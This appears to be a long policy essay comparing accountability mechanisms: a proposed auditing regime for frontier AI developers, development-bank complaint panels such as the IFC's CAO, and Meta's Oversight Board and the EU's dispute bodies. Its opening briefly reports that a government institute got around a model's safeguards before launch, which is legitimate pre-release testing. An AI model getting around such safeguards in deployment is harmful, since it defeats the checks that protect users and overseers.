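Gadinis thinks the danger of presidential control is a reason not to create an AI regulator at all. He notes that developers already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test their models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and published the result. But he argues that companies cannot themselves provide an independent check that they followed their own procedures. He wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to verify that developers meet it.

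His model is accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years it operated as a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

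This arrangement would make it harder for a president to rewrite the standards or punish a particular company. It would also give auditors more definite standards to apply than the Accord's vague promise of working controls. But accounting standards bind companies because public law requires their use. In the United States, the SEC can act against a listed company that files misleading accounts, and investors can sue. Pressure from the SEC also produced the independent international board that Gadinis admires.

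Private oversight of auditors failed badly too. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was found to have approved misleading accounts, Congress created a board, whose members the SEC appoints, to inspect and discipline audit firms. An AI standards body would likewise need a law requiring developers to meet its standards and correct the faults its auditors found. So that enforcement would not depend on the president, Congress could let state attorneys general and injured people sue developers that refused to comply.

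## Do findings alone lead to remedies? The record of development-bank panels

Few of the legal powers that bind companies apply to development banks, which are owned by member governments. Treaties and national statutes shield them from most lawsuits, and no outside regulator can fine them. For more than thirty years, people harmed by bank-financed projects have depended mainly on the banks' own independent accountability mechanisms, which can find fault but cannot order a remedy. The record of these mechanisms is therefore a test of whether findings alone lead to remedies.

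### How the World Bank Group's panels work

The World Bank created the first of these mechanisms, the Inspection Panel, in 1993, after a campaign by people in India who were losing their homes to dams on the Narmada river. The Panel hears complaints about projects that the Bank finances for governments. The CAO, which investigated the Mundra power station, followed in 1999. It covers private projects backed by the IFC or the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investors against political risks.

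The Panel is harder to use than the CAO. At least two people must complain together, they must already have raised the problem with the Bank's staff, and the Bank's Board, whose members represent governments, must approve any investigation. A single person can complain to the CAO, which decides for itself whether to investigate and can start an investigation without a complaint. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), which the Boards commissioned while considering whether to merge their mechanisms, found that the CAO sets a "lower bar" for complainants. Borrowers have no duty to tell local people that either body exists.

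A complaint can lead to mediation or to an investigation. In mediation, a neutral facilitator helps the complainants negotiate with the company or government agency that runs the project. Nobody rules on who was at fault, and either side can walk away. An investigation examines whether the bank followed its own policies and, if not, whether that contributed to the harm. The CAO offers mediation first and turns to its investigators if either side declines or the talks fail. At the World Bank, a separate Dispute Resolution Service handles mediation, and complainants can use it only if the Panel has recommended an investigation.

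When investigators find that the bank broke its policies, the bank's management writes an action plan and submits it to the Board. The Panel has no mandate to recommend what the plan should contain. The CAO can make recommendations and comment on the plan, but management still writes it. One practical reason is that management holds the loan contract, controls the budget, and usually needs the borrower's consent to change anything at the project. A panel that wrote the plan could promise things that neither the bank nor the borrower could deliver. But this also lets the officials at fault decide how much to do about the violations.

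### Where complaints fail

Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction* (2025) is the fullest count of what complainants get. It covers all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms through 2022. In public documents, it identified 1,758 commitments, meaning explicit promises of corrective action by a bank or its client. It also draws on 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints, mostly with community members and the groups that had helped them.

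In the study, 15% of closed complaints led to a commitment and 10% to a completed one. Among eligible complaints, meaning those that a mechanism accepted as falling within its rules, the shares were 46% and 31%. Both pairs imply that mechanisms accept about a third of complaints. On average, 73% of eligible complaints produced an investigation report or a mediated agreement.

| Stage reached | Complaints out of 100 | Drop from the previous stage |
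|---|---|---|
| Filed and since closed | 100 | |
| Accepted as eligible | About 33 | 67 |
| Investigation report or mediated agreement | About 24 | 9 |
| At least one commitment | 15 | 9 |
| At least one commitment completed | 10 | 5 |

Most complaints therefore fail before anyone has investigated them or brought the two sides together. Campaigners most often discuss the complaints that fail after a bank makes a promise. There are far fewer of these, but they still make up one in three of the complaints that get that far.

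The exact figures are less certain than the pattern, because the study uses several totals. In its appendix, 280 of 2,147 closed complaints (13%) led to commitments. Another passage excludes the European Investment Bank, which publishes too little about outcomes, and gives 255 of 1,796 (14%), with 174 reaching a completed commitment. Accountability Counsel's *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms* (2025), a newsletter about the study, applies the 15% and 10% to all 2,270 complaints, some of which were still open. It also describes the 10% as cases in which the commitments were "fully completed", whereas the full study includes complaints with only one of several commitments completed.

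The share of complaints found eligible is the least certain figure. The study mentions 448 eligible complaints in its set of 1,796, which would be 25%. But it then says that 193 of those 448 had a completed commitment, more than the 174 it found among all closed complaints, partly because the 193 includes complaints that a mechanism later merged with others. The study's figures on outside help support a higher share. Mechanisms accepted 26% of complaints from people who had no support from a campaign or legal group, and between 65% and 79% of complaints from those who did. Since only 13.5% of complainants had such support, the overall rate is just under a third.

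A complaint can be rejected fairly, for example because it concerns a matter outside the mechanism's remit or a project the bank never financed. Other complaints end because the bank's staff resolve the problem informally. The Inspection Panel is as likely to close a complaint outside its formal process as within it, and the study does not count the help people may get that way. But Accountability Counsel's *Eligibility Bottlenecks and the Story of a Complaint* (2021) found that many complaints end early for reasons nobody has recorded, so outsiders cannot tell how many deserved a hearing.

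Complaints do much better once a mechanism takes them up. In an earlier analysis of 1,644 closed complaints, *Charting the path of every single complaint*, Tsutsui (2024) concluded that a complaint most likely leads to nothing, but that an investigation usually finds a breach of policy and a mediation usually ends in an agreement. In the 2025 study, more than 80% of complaints that completed either process produced at least one commitment, again excluding the European Investment Bank. Banks seldom ignore a finding altogether, but these figures don't show what they promised to do.

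### What complainants are promised, and what they get

Investigations mostly lead banks to promise changes to their own procedures. Of 94 commitments to write or revise guidance for staff, 93 came from investigations, as did 169 of 176 commitments to change how a bank handles projects. Mediation is more likely to produce something a complainant can use. It accounted for 50 of 69 promises of cash compensation, 17 of 19 promises of educational support and 9 of 11 promises of housing.

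This doesn't prove that mediation works better. A company that agrees to mediate is already somewhat willing to negotiate, and cases with more stubborn companies go to the investigators. Mediation also lets complainants negotiate directly with the company whose project harmed them, and that company can repair a well or pay for lost crops. An investigation examines the bank, so it naturally leads to promises about the bank. The study doesn't give completion rates for the two routes, so we can't tell from it whether mediated promises are kept more often.

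In Haiti, an industrial park financed by the Inter-American Development Bank displaced more than 400 farming families. The families reached an agreement through the bank's mediators, and by 2025 more than 50 of them had received replacement land. Hundreds more had received farming equipment, vocational training or help to start a small business. Sugar-cane workers in Nicaragua used CAO mediation to win health support and safer handling of farm chemicals, but could not get the company to stop spraying from the air.

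About half of the commitments (900 of 1,758) had been completed. Banks or their clients had cancelled 6%, and another 12% were unfinished when monitoring ended. The rest were still under way or planned, or had no known status. Banks completed 61% of promises about their internal operations, compared with 46% of promises of compensation and 40% of promises to restore livelihoods. Across all the mechanisms in nearly thirty years, the researchers could confirm only 35 completed commitments to pay cash. They also found four promises to apologise, all of which were kept.

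Even the completion figures may overstate how much the banks have done. The Inspection Panel's cases have one of the best rates, with 284 of 412 commitments completed (69%), compared with 50% for the CAO. But most of the Panel's figures come from reports by the Bank's management that nobody has independently verified. Since 2020 the Panel has been able to check some action plans itself, but only with the Board's approval.

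The Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya shows how far such a report can differ from the complainants' account. The project displaced a Maasai community, and the Panel found several faults in the resettlement. Management later reported that it had completed every action in its plan, including building five additional houses for families the resettlement had missed. Community members told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed houses and that the new ones were inadequate. They also alleged that the Bank's client had paid people 40,000 shillings each to say the plan had been carried out.

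The study has biases. Accountability Counsel represents complainants, and it reached most of its interviewees through groups that had supported them. People without that support probably fared worse. The researchers also avoided some of the most traumatised complainants for fear of harming them further. But they gave little priority to interviewing bank staff, who might have disputed some accounts. In 21 of the 25 complaints, interviewees described threats, violence or other retaliation, but the sample is not representative.

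Counting commitments is also a crude way to measure remedy, because a training course for bank officials and a new house each count as one. The count also doesn't reflect delay. A development-bank complaint takes more than three years on average to produce a report or an agreement, according to Accountability Counsel's *A new decade of complaints*.

### Tata Mundra in the American courts

The Mundra fishing families were among the minority who got a finding in their favour. The IFC's first reply to the CAO's 2013 audit disputed many of its conclusions and contained no action plan. The IFC published one some weeks later, after campaign groups protested. It also had a stronger tool than a plan of studies, because its loan agreement allowed it to withdraw its support if the power company broke the loan's environmental and social conditions. It never did so, and lost that option when the company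 repaid the loan.

By then the families had gone to court. In 2015 Budha Ismail Jam and other fishers and farmers, together with a local village, sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based. They argued that the IFC had been negligent and had failed to enforce the conditions of its loan, and they cited the CAO's audit.

The courts first had to interpret a 1945 statute that gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but a 1976 law allows people to sue foreign governments over their commercial activities. The IFC argued that its own immunity had stayed as it was in 1945, and two lower courts agreed. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to one, holding that the immunity of international organisations changes along with that of governments.

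The fishers still had to show that their claim was based on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. They pointed to decisions IFC staff made in Washington about approving and supervising the loan. The district court dismissed the case in 2020, holding that the core of the complaint was the construction and operation of a power station in India. The appeals court agreed in 2021, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

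No court decided whether the IFC was liable for what had happened at Mundra. The CAO's finding gave the families evidence but could not make a court hear it. Unlike a federal agency that rejects GAO's advice, the IFC knew after 2022 that US courts would rarely hear claims against it for harm a borrower had caused abroad.

### Bridge International Academies

The IFC did more for the victims in a case where the harm was easier for outsiders to understand. It had invested $13.5 million in Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya and several other countries. While looking into an earlier complaint, CAO staff heard allegations that school employees had sexually abused pupils. Unlike the Inspection Panel, the CAO could open an investigation on its own initiative. It did so in September 2020, without a child or parent having to come forward.

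The IFC sold its stake in March 2022, before the investigation ended. The CAO concluded that the IFC had failed to assess or monitor the risk of child sexual abuse at the schools. In 2023 the news site The Intercept alleged that IFC management had interfered with the investigation. The law firm Freshfields later found no "intent to obstruct or frustrate" the CAO, but thought the IFC could have cooperated more promptly and rigorously, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026).

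The IFC published its action plan in March 2024. It offered to fund services for survivors, such as counselling and health care, but not to pay the financial compensation their advocates had wanted. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, apologised for the trauma the children had suffered. Two years later the IFC was still carrying out the plan and the CAO was still monitoring it.

The IFC took no further action at Mundra once its loan was repaid, but at Bridge it agreed to spend its own money on people harmed by a company it no longer had a stake in. Press coverage of child abuse probably contributed a good deal to that decision, so the case partly supports the view that publicity works. But survivors waited more than three years for a plan, and publicity did not secure the payments that would have cost the IFC most and set the clearest precedent.

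### Who should pay

Bridge raised the question of whether a lender should pay for harm its client caused, which the IFC had avoided for years. An outside review for the World Bank Group had recommended that the IFC contribute to remedies when its own failures had helped cause the harm. The IFC published a draft policy on remedy in 2023 and an interim version, the Remedial Action Framework, in 2025. The framework leaves the main responsibility with the client. The IFC's role is mostly to prepare for harm in advance, press the client to act, and support it with measures such as fact-finding and technical advice. The World Bank Group task force reported in March 2026 that the IFC was still piloting the framework. It thought the pilot, together with a new policy on how the IFC exits investments, might reduce disputes about former clients but would not end them.

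Accountability Counsel wants banks to go further and set money aside before anything goes wrong, in their own budgets and in their clients'. At present, officials who accept that people deserve compensation must first find the funds, which can take years. If a client deposited money at the start of a loan, and the contract kept it in place until any complaint was resolved, the money would also still be there after the client repaid the loan. At Mundra, that would have removed much of the advantage of leaving early. Interviewees described early exits in six of the 25 complaints. In São José dos Campos, Brazil, investigators found that living conditions in one community had deteriorated during the nine years that the Inter-American Development Bank was involved in its resettlement. The bank told the residents that it was no longer financing the project.

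One reason the banks are cautious is that a payment to one community might look like an admission of fault and encourage others to sue. Accountability Counsel observes that bank lawyers avoid even words such as "remedy" where they think the word could create liability. In the Mundra case, the IFC told the Supreme Court that a ruling against it would expose development banks to a flood of foreign claims. The Court thought this fear exaggerated, partly because many suits would fail for lack of a connection to the United States, as the fishers' own suit later did. That outcome makes the liability argument weaker than it was in 2019, and a bank can also pay without admitting fault, as companies do when they settle lawsuits.

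A better argument against making the bank pay is the client's responsibility. The client builds the plant, employs the staff and takes most of the profit, and the bank may have supplied only a small part of the money. If the bank paid for everything, its member governments would be covering a private company's costs with funds meant for development. This is a good reason to make the client pay first, but it doesn't justify the bank paying nothing when an investigation has found that its own poor supervision contributed to the harm.

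Banks also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. A client that expected the IFC to compensate its neighbours might spend less on protecting them. Deposits from clients would largely avoid this, because each client would be risking its own money. However, they would make loans more expensive, and some companies would borrow instead from lenders that scrutinise environmental effects less closely. Moral hazard also affects the bank, which has less reason to supervise well if it never pays for poor supervision.

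### When the board rejects a finding

The findings in all these cases stood, but in June 2026 the IFC's Board overruled a CAO finding about microfinance in Cambodia. The CAO had begun investigating in early 2022, after 18 borrowers there complained of predatory lending and aggressive debt collection by microfinance companies. The IFC had invested in six of the lenders. The CAO's report, sent to the Board in October 2025, found that the IFC had not complied with its sustainability policy and that borrowers had suffered as a result. Human Rights Watch (2026) described the documented harm as extensive.

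IFC management replied that the policy did not cover the protection of microfinance customers and that the whole investigation was therefore outside the CAO's remit. The Board sided with management. IFC (2026) announced that there had been "no policy noncompliance", but that the Board had approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants. Under the plan, IFC would hire a local facilitator to help them seek easier loan terms and would put them in touch with Cambodian complaint services.

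The CAO's director general, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation the next day. Less than two weeks later the Board told the CAO to suspend its other cases about the treatment of microfinance customers and to accept no new ones until it had discussed the policy. The notice from CAO (2026) lists nine such cases from Cambodia and one from Rwanda.

Whether a sustainability policy covers consumer protection is a fair legal question, and the Board has promised to consider it when it next revises the policy. How the Board settled it is harder to defend. According to ICIJ, management raised the same kind of objection in 2023 but withdrew it, and the investigation went ahead. A court would normally decide whether it had jurisdiction before hearing the evidence, and it would not leave that decision to the defendant's board.

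The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) argues that the decision lets the Bank ignore any inconvenient finding in future, and that it denied harmed communities a meaningful chance of remedy. The campaign group is probably right about the precedent, but less clearly right about remedy. The 18 complainants were offered individual help, which many people with a finding in their favour never get, and the CAO was to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they wanted the same without waiting for an investigation. But the Board granted this help as an exception, and other borrowers with the same lenders and problems cannot claim it.

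A board can also weaken a finding by withholding it. ICIJ had earlier reported that the IFC's Board held back a CAO report on abuses at a Liberian rubber company for more than a year. A system that relies on publicity to produce remedies must let the reviewer publish without permission. Auditors under the White House Accord, for example, need only report to a committee of the developer's own board. That committee could decide, as the IFC's Board did, that the rule in question does not apply.

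### The merger of 2026

The Cambodian decision came about two weeks after the World Bank Group's Boards agreed to merge the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO. The new mechanism will investigate, mediate and advise under a single head who reports to the Boards, not management. World Bank Group (2026) presented the merger as a way to make complaining simpler and said "no active or pending cases will be affected". The Board suspended the microfinance cases within a month, for reasons it did not connect with the merger.

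A single place to file complaints should help people who do not know which arm of the World Bank Group financed the project next to them. The World Bank Group task force found that complainants struggle to learn that the complaint mechanisms exist and to tell them apart. Since most complaints fail at intake, simplifying that stage could do more good than improving action plans.

But the Boards approved the merger before anyone had written the new mechanism's rules. They have promised "non-regression", meaning rules no weaker than the existing ones, which leaves a lot open because the existing mechanisms differ so much. The new body might need the Board's permission to investigate, as the Panel does, or decide for itself, as the CAO does. The promise also doesn't settle whether it could recommend remedies, start its own investigations or check every action plan. People harmed by government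 projects would gain a great deal if the Boards took the stronger rule in each case, but little would change except the name if they kept separate rules for public and private projects.

It was also unclear who would choose the merged body's head. The CAO's policy puts civil society representatives on the committee that selects its director, and Accountability Counsel's *60 Civil Society Organizations Call on the World Bank Group* (2026) asked the Boards to do the same for the merged body. An article in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* criticizes the Boards for releasing the task force's final report only after they had made their decision. Dabang's *Nigeria’s Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office* (2026) reported that Pam, who chairs the Inspection Panel, became the CAO's acting head in July, until the merged body has a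 permanent head.

### What binding power might have changed

Findings have some effect. Banks usually respond with promises and keep about half of them. But most promises that follow an investigation are about the bank's future conduct. Promises of compensation are rarer and less likely to be kept.

The study cannot show whether binding power would have led to more remedies, because none of the mechanisms it covers can order its bank to compensate anyone, so there are no binding rulings to compare. Accountability Counsel itself treats binding recommendations as a task for the "next generation" of mechanisms. No one knows how many people escaped harm because a bank changed its procedures after an earlier complaint. If those changes prevent harm, the figures understate what findings achieve.

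Binding power would also not help the two-thirds of complaints that are never admitted, and it could lead to more being excluded. A bank that had to obey every ruling would have a stronger reason to narrow the kinds of complaint its mechanism could hear. The IFC's Board did this over microfinance even though the CAO could only make recommendations. A developer that agreed to binding review of its models would have the same incentive, so the agreement would need to specify who decides what the reviewer may examine.

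In one respect, an AI developer has less excuse than a bank for not acting on a review's findings. The IFC had to persuade a power company to act, but a developer can change or withdraw its own models without anyone's permission.

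## Does binding power over single cases change wider conduct? Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board issues both orders and advice in the same cases, so it is possible to compare their effects and see what binding orders add, which the development banks' record does not allow. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can refuse a recommendation to change the rule or the software that caused a mistake.

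### How the Board works

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Board in 2018, after scandals over personal data and election misinformation had badly damaged its reputation. It published the Board's charter in 2019, and the Board began work in 2020. The charter requires Meta to carry out the Board's ruling on a post promptly, unless doing so could break the law. Meta cannot amend the charter without the support of a majority of the Board's members and a majority of the trustees who manage the Board's money.

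That money is held in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take back what it has paid in. Meta chose the first trustees and the four original co-chairs, and Meta and the co-chairs then chose the other founding members together. Members serve three-year terms and can stay for up to nine years. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for ruling against Meta.

Most cases start with a user who has lost an appeal inside Meta over its decision about a post. Meta can also refer difficult cases. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, the Board received 558,235 appeals that year and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. It looks for cases that could affect many users or raise important questions about Meta's policies. A panel of members hears a full case, and a majority of the Board must approve the panel's draft decision.

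In 2024, 31 of the Board's 65 decisions were short summary decisions, which it issues when Meta admits a mistake and reverses itself after learning that the Board is interested in a post. Federal agencies often do much the same after a company protests to GAO. The user gets a quick remedy, but only because the Board picked that post from more than half a million appeals.

The Board's orders are usually simple to carry out. In September 2026, for example, it ruled that Meta should remove a deepfake video of a British local politician for hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). The charter requires Meta only to consider whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to identical posts that remain online in a similar context. The Board influences how Meta treats everyone else mainly by making recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly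 within 60 days.

### Hun Sen and Donald Trump

On 8 January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, livestreamed a speech on Facebook. He threatened opponents who accused his party of buying votes, saying they could face the courts or a beating from his supporters. Meta decided that the video broke its rules against inciting violence, but left it up because it considered a prime minister's words newsworthy. It then referred the case to the Board.

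On 29 June, less than four weeks before a general election, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It also recommended suspending Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for six months. Meta took the video down, and Cambodia's government barred the Board's members from the country. At the end of August, after the election, Meta declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta said it rejected the advice because a suspension would fall outside its normal penalties and its rules on public figures during civil unrest. That is a reasonable concern, but the order was also much easier to follow than the advice. By late June the video was nearly six months old, and most of the people it might intimidate had probably seen or heard about it. A suspension would have cut off a head of government from his main online audience and might have put Meta's business in Cambodia at risk. The 60-day deadline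 also let Meta wait until after the vote to reply.

The Board's ruling on Donald Trump led Facebook to change its penalties for public figures. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after his supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and asked the Board to review the decision. In May, the Board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend him but wrong to make the suspension indefinite, because its rules contained no such penalty. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty. Facebook wrote a new scale of penalties for public figures in times of unrest, set Trump's suspension at two years, and reinstated him in early 2023.

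In that case, a binding order about one person's accounts led to a general rule. But the Board left the content of the rule to Facebook, much as ICANN's panel sent the .web dispute back to ICANN's own board. The Board also could not make Facebook answer all of its questions. The company declined to answer seven of the 46, including some about whether its platform's design had amplified Trump's posts.

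### How much advice Meta takes

Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The Board's own annual report puts the figure at 74%, but that includes recommendations that Meta is still working on or describes as work it already does. The share is much lower under stricter definitions of adoption.

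| What counts as adoption | Recommendations | Share of 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it in full | 60 | 19% |
| The above, plus those it demonstrably did in part | 107 | 34% |
| The above, plus those Meta says it did or already does, without published proof | 154 | 49% |
| The above, plus those on which Meta reports progress | 243 | 77% |

These figures are from August 2025. The Board gives a total of 317 recommendations, but its categories add up to 315, and the four favourable categories make up 77%, not 74%. These discrepancies matter much less than the choice of what to count.

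The strictest count is unfair to Meta in one way, because some of the 89 recommendations in progress were recent or need years of engineering. Meta had demonstrably carried out 27% of the recommendations not in progress in full and another 21% in part. The 47 recommendations without published proof are harder to interpret. Meta may have made some of the changes without documenting them, or it may already have been doing what the Board asked, in which case the recommendation changed nothing.

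Meta had openly declined 46 recommendations, 12 of them after studying whether they were feasible. The Board classed another 26 as omitted or reframed, up from 16 a year earlier. The number Meta had demonstrably adopted in full or in part also rose, from 75 to 107.

Meta publishes its own figures twice a year. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix by Meta gives the status of 89 of them, with 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and two on which Meta will give no further updates. The appendix leaves out most of the recommendations on which Meta had already stopped reporting, so the 24% marked complete is not a success rate.

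Meta also marks a recommendation "complete" when it has finished work on it, even if it has not done everything the Board asked. It listed eight recommendations about transparency as complete but described all eight as implemented "in part". Two of them concerned CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow the spread of posts until Meta closed it in 2024. The Board wanted former CrowdTangle users to get access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. It would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta built a new application portal, refused to share the list on privacy grounds and marked the recommendation complete.

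The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers and other users could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta pointed to its public record of improvements to the tool and closed that recommendation too. The Board had set measurable tests to prevent vague claims of success, but it could not require Meta to apply them.

A statute can secure disclosures that the Board's advice did not. In the Trump case, the Board recommended that Facebook publish how many accounts, pages and profiles it restricted, and why, for every region and country. Meta now publishes this information for EU countries in reports required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It treats the recommendation as complete, although the Board had asked for worldwide figures.

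### What the advice has changed

Some of the Board's advice has affected far more people than its orders. In February 2024 it ruled on a video edited to make President Joe Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up, so the binding part of the decision changed nothing. But the Board also recommended labelling altered content, and Meta began adding labels that May. Over 29 days in October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram.

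Other recommendations have changed how Meta punishes its users. Since early 2025, people who break one of Meta's less serious rules for the first time have been able to avoid a strike on their account by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly three million people started the exercise in three months, and more than 80% of them finished it.

In 2021 the Board took up a case about an Instagram post on Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Meta had removed the post by mistake, and restored it without an order after the Board selected the case. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their content because of a government request. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) describes the company's response, which took years: more detailed notices to people whose posts it restricts after a formal government report. According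 to Turner, Meta now notifies nearly everyone whose content it restricts under local law.

The Board cannot take all the credit for these changes, because Meta and other companies were already developing shared technical standards for identifying AI-generated images. The Board's measurements also have limits. It had advised Meta to stop removing nearly every post that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", to refer to people on its list of dangerous individuals. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Board's data team found a 19.5% rise in the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. But the team compared different months, so events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

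Meta has been slower to accept advice that would expose its performance. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked it to develop measures of how well its election policies worked and to publish the results. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no such public measures. Meta often published how many accounts it had removed or advertisements it had stored, but not how many of its decisions were wrong.

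Two recent mistakes had prompted the complaint. Meta had wrongly taken action against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. Its fraud controls had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The Board thought Meta's existing safeguards should have caught the first error and that expert reviewers should have looked at the second.

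### Decisions the Board could not reach

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the company's most important policy change in recent years, which did not come from an Oversight Board case. Meta would end its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations assessed false claims, and replace it with Community Notes, written by users. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech and cut back automated searches for less serious violations.

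The Board could rule on individual posts affected by the new policies, but it could not block the policies themselves. Dawn reported that in April the Board criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily" and recommended that the company study their effects. One recommendation was to compare the speed, accuracy and volume of Community Notes and fact-checking when false information endangered the public. At the end of 2025 Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

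In November 2025 the Board accepted a request from Meta for advice on introducing Community Notes outside the United States. That gave the Board a chance to influence the expansion, but Meta chose the question and could reject the answer. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels, told AFP that Meta's moderation had "rather gotten worse" since the Board began. He thought effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change Meta's systems. Part of his complaint is that Meta now moderates less. Some users would welcome that, but the Board had no power to decide how much Meta moderates.

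### The pilot on account bans

The Board's powers have grown in one area. Users have long been able to appeal to it about posts, but not about losing an account, which can cut them off from friends, photographs and customers. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reports that the Board and Meta discussed allowing account appeals for more than a year before agreeing to a pilot. The Trump case involved suspended accounts, but not a permanent ban.

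Meta chose the first case, its ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers whose owner had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board upheld the ban in June 2026. Its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* also lists faults in how Meta handles bans generally. Meta had been slow to review the threats, leaving the journalist at risk. It did not publish the restrictions that Instagram accounts face before being banned. For the gravest violations, it had no long temporary suspension to use instead of a permanent ban.

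The Board set out principles for fairer bans, including detailed reasons, a chance for users to argue their case in writing, and human review of borderline cases. Meta is not bound to follow them. The Board's decision was binding only on whether one account should stay closed, and on that the Board sided with Meta.

On 2 December 2026 the Board announced another account case. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta had banned an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. Meta referred this case too, and the account's owner had not appealed. The case raises the question of whether a name and picture alone can justify a ban. But a pilot that uses cases Meta chooses will reveal less about wrongful bans than one that lets banned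 users bring their own cases.

### Shrinking contributions

Meta committed $130 million when it set up the trust and another $150 million in 2022. According to the Board's annual report, Meta contributed a further $30 million in 2024 to fund the Board through 2027. MediaPost reports the contribution as $30 million a year for three years, but the Board is more likely to be right about its own trust.

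In 2026 Meta extended the funding through 2028. Carozza's announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, doesn't give an amount, but MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts it at $13 million. That is a tenth of the first commitment and less than half the 2024 contribution.

The trust may still hold money from earlier payments, so $13 million is not necessarily the Board's budget for a year. The Board also cut its costs in 2024. But smaller payments make it more dependent on Meta's goodwill, because it will need another before the end of 2028. Meta could shut the Board down by letting the money run out, without disobeying it. So far this has not made the Board noticeably timid. It criticised Meta's account bans and election work within months of the latest extension.

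### Europe's non-binding dispute bodies

In the European Union, users can also take a dispute with Meta to a body that the company did not create. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets national regulators certify independent bodies to settle disputes over posts and accounts. Nine such bodies now operate in eight countries. Users pay little or nothing, and platforms cover most of the cost. The bodies' decisions do not bind platforms, but platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith.

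User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has the best data on what platforms do after such a body reviews a case. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in 2025 platforms ended up treating the disputed content as User Rights thought they should in 64.9% of cases. The rate was nearly 90% at TikTok but about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which the platform had nothing to change because User Rights agreed with it. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

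Staff of User Rights and of Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, wrote the article. Both organisations would benefit if platforms took the system more seriously. But a general bias in favour of dispute bodies would not explain why TikTok did so much better than Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe, a larger body in Dublin, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. When it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It still does not receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions.

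The problem is worst for banned users. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got enough material to review fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, even when the user had supplied the details the platforms had agreed to accept. A default decision formally favours the user, but no outsider has examined the ban and the platform does not have to lift it.

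Some users do get a remedy. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture the following March. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 other disputes, mostly over hateful posts. When the Centre reviewed the content in these disputes, it disagreed with platforms 68% of the time. But Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the offending content stayed online in the vast majority of these cases. Hughes runs the Centre and was the Oversight Board's first director.

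Counting rulings against platforms therefore exaggerates what users get. The European Commission has described the bodies as "restoring content and accounts" because they overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms lost 6,641 of 7,770 decided disputes in the second half. Neither figure shows how many posts or accounts the platforms restored.

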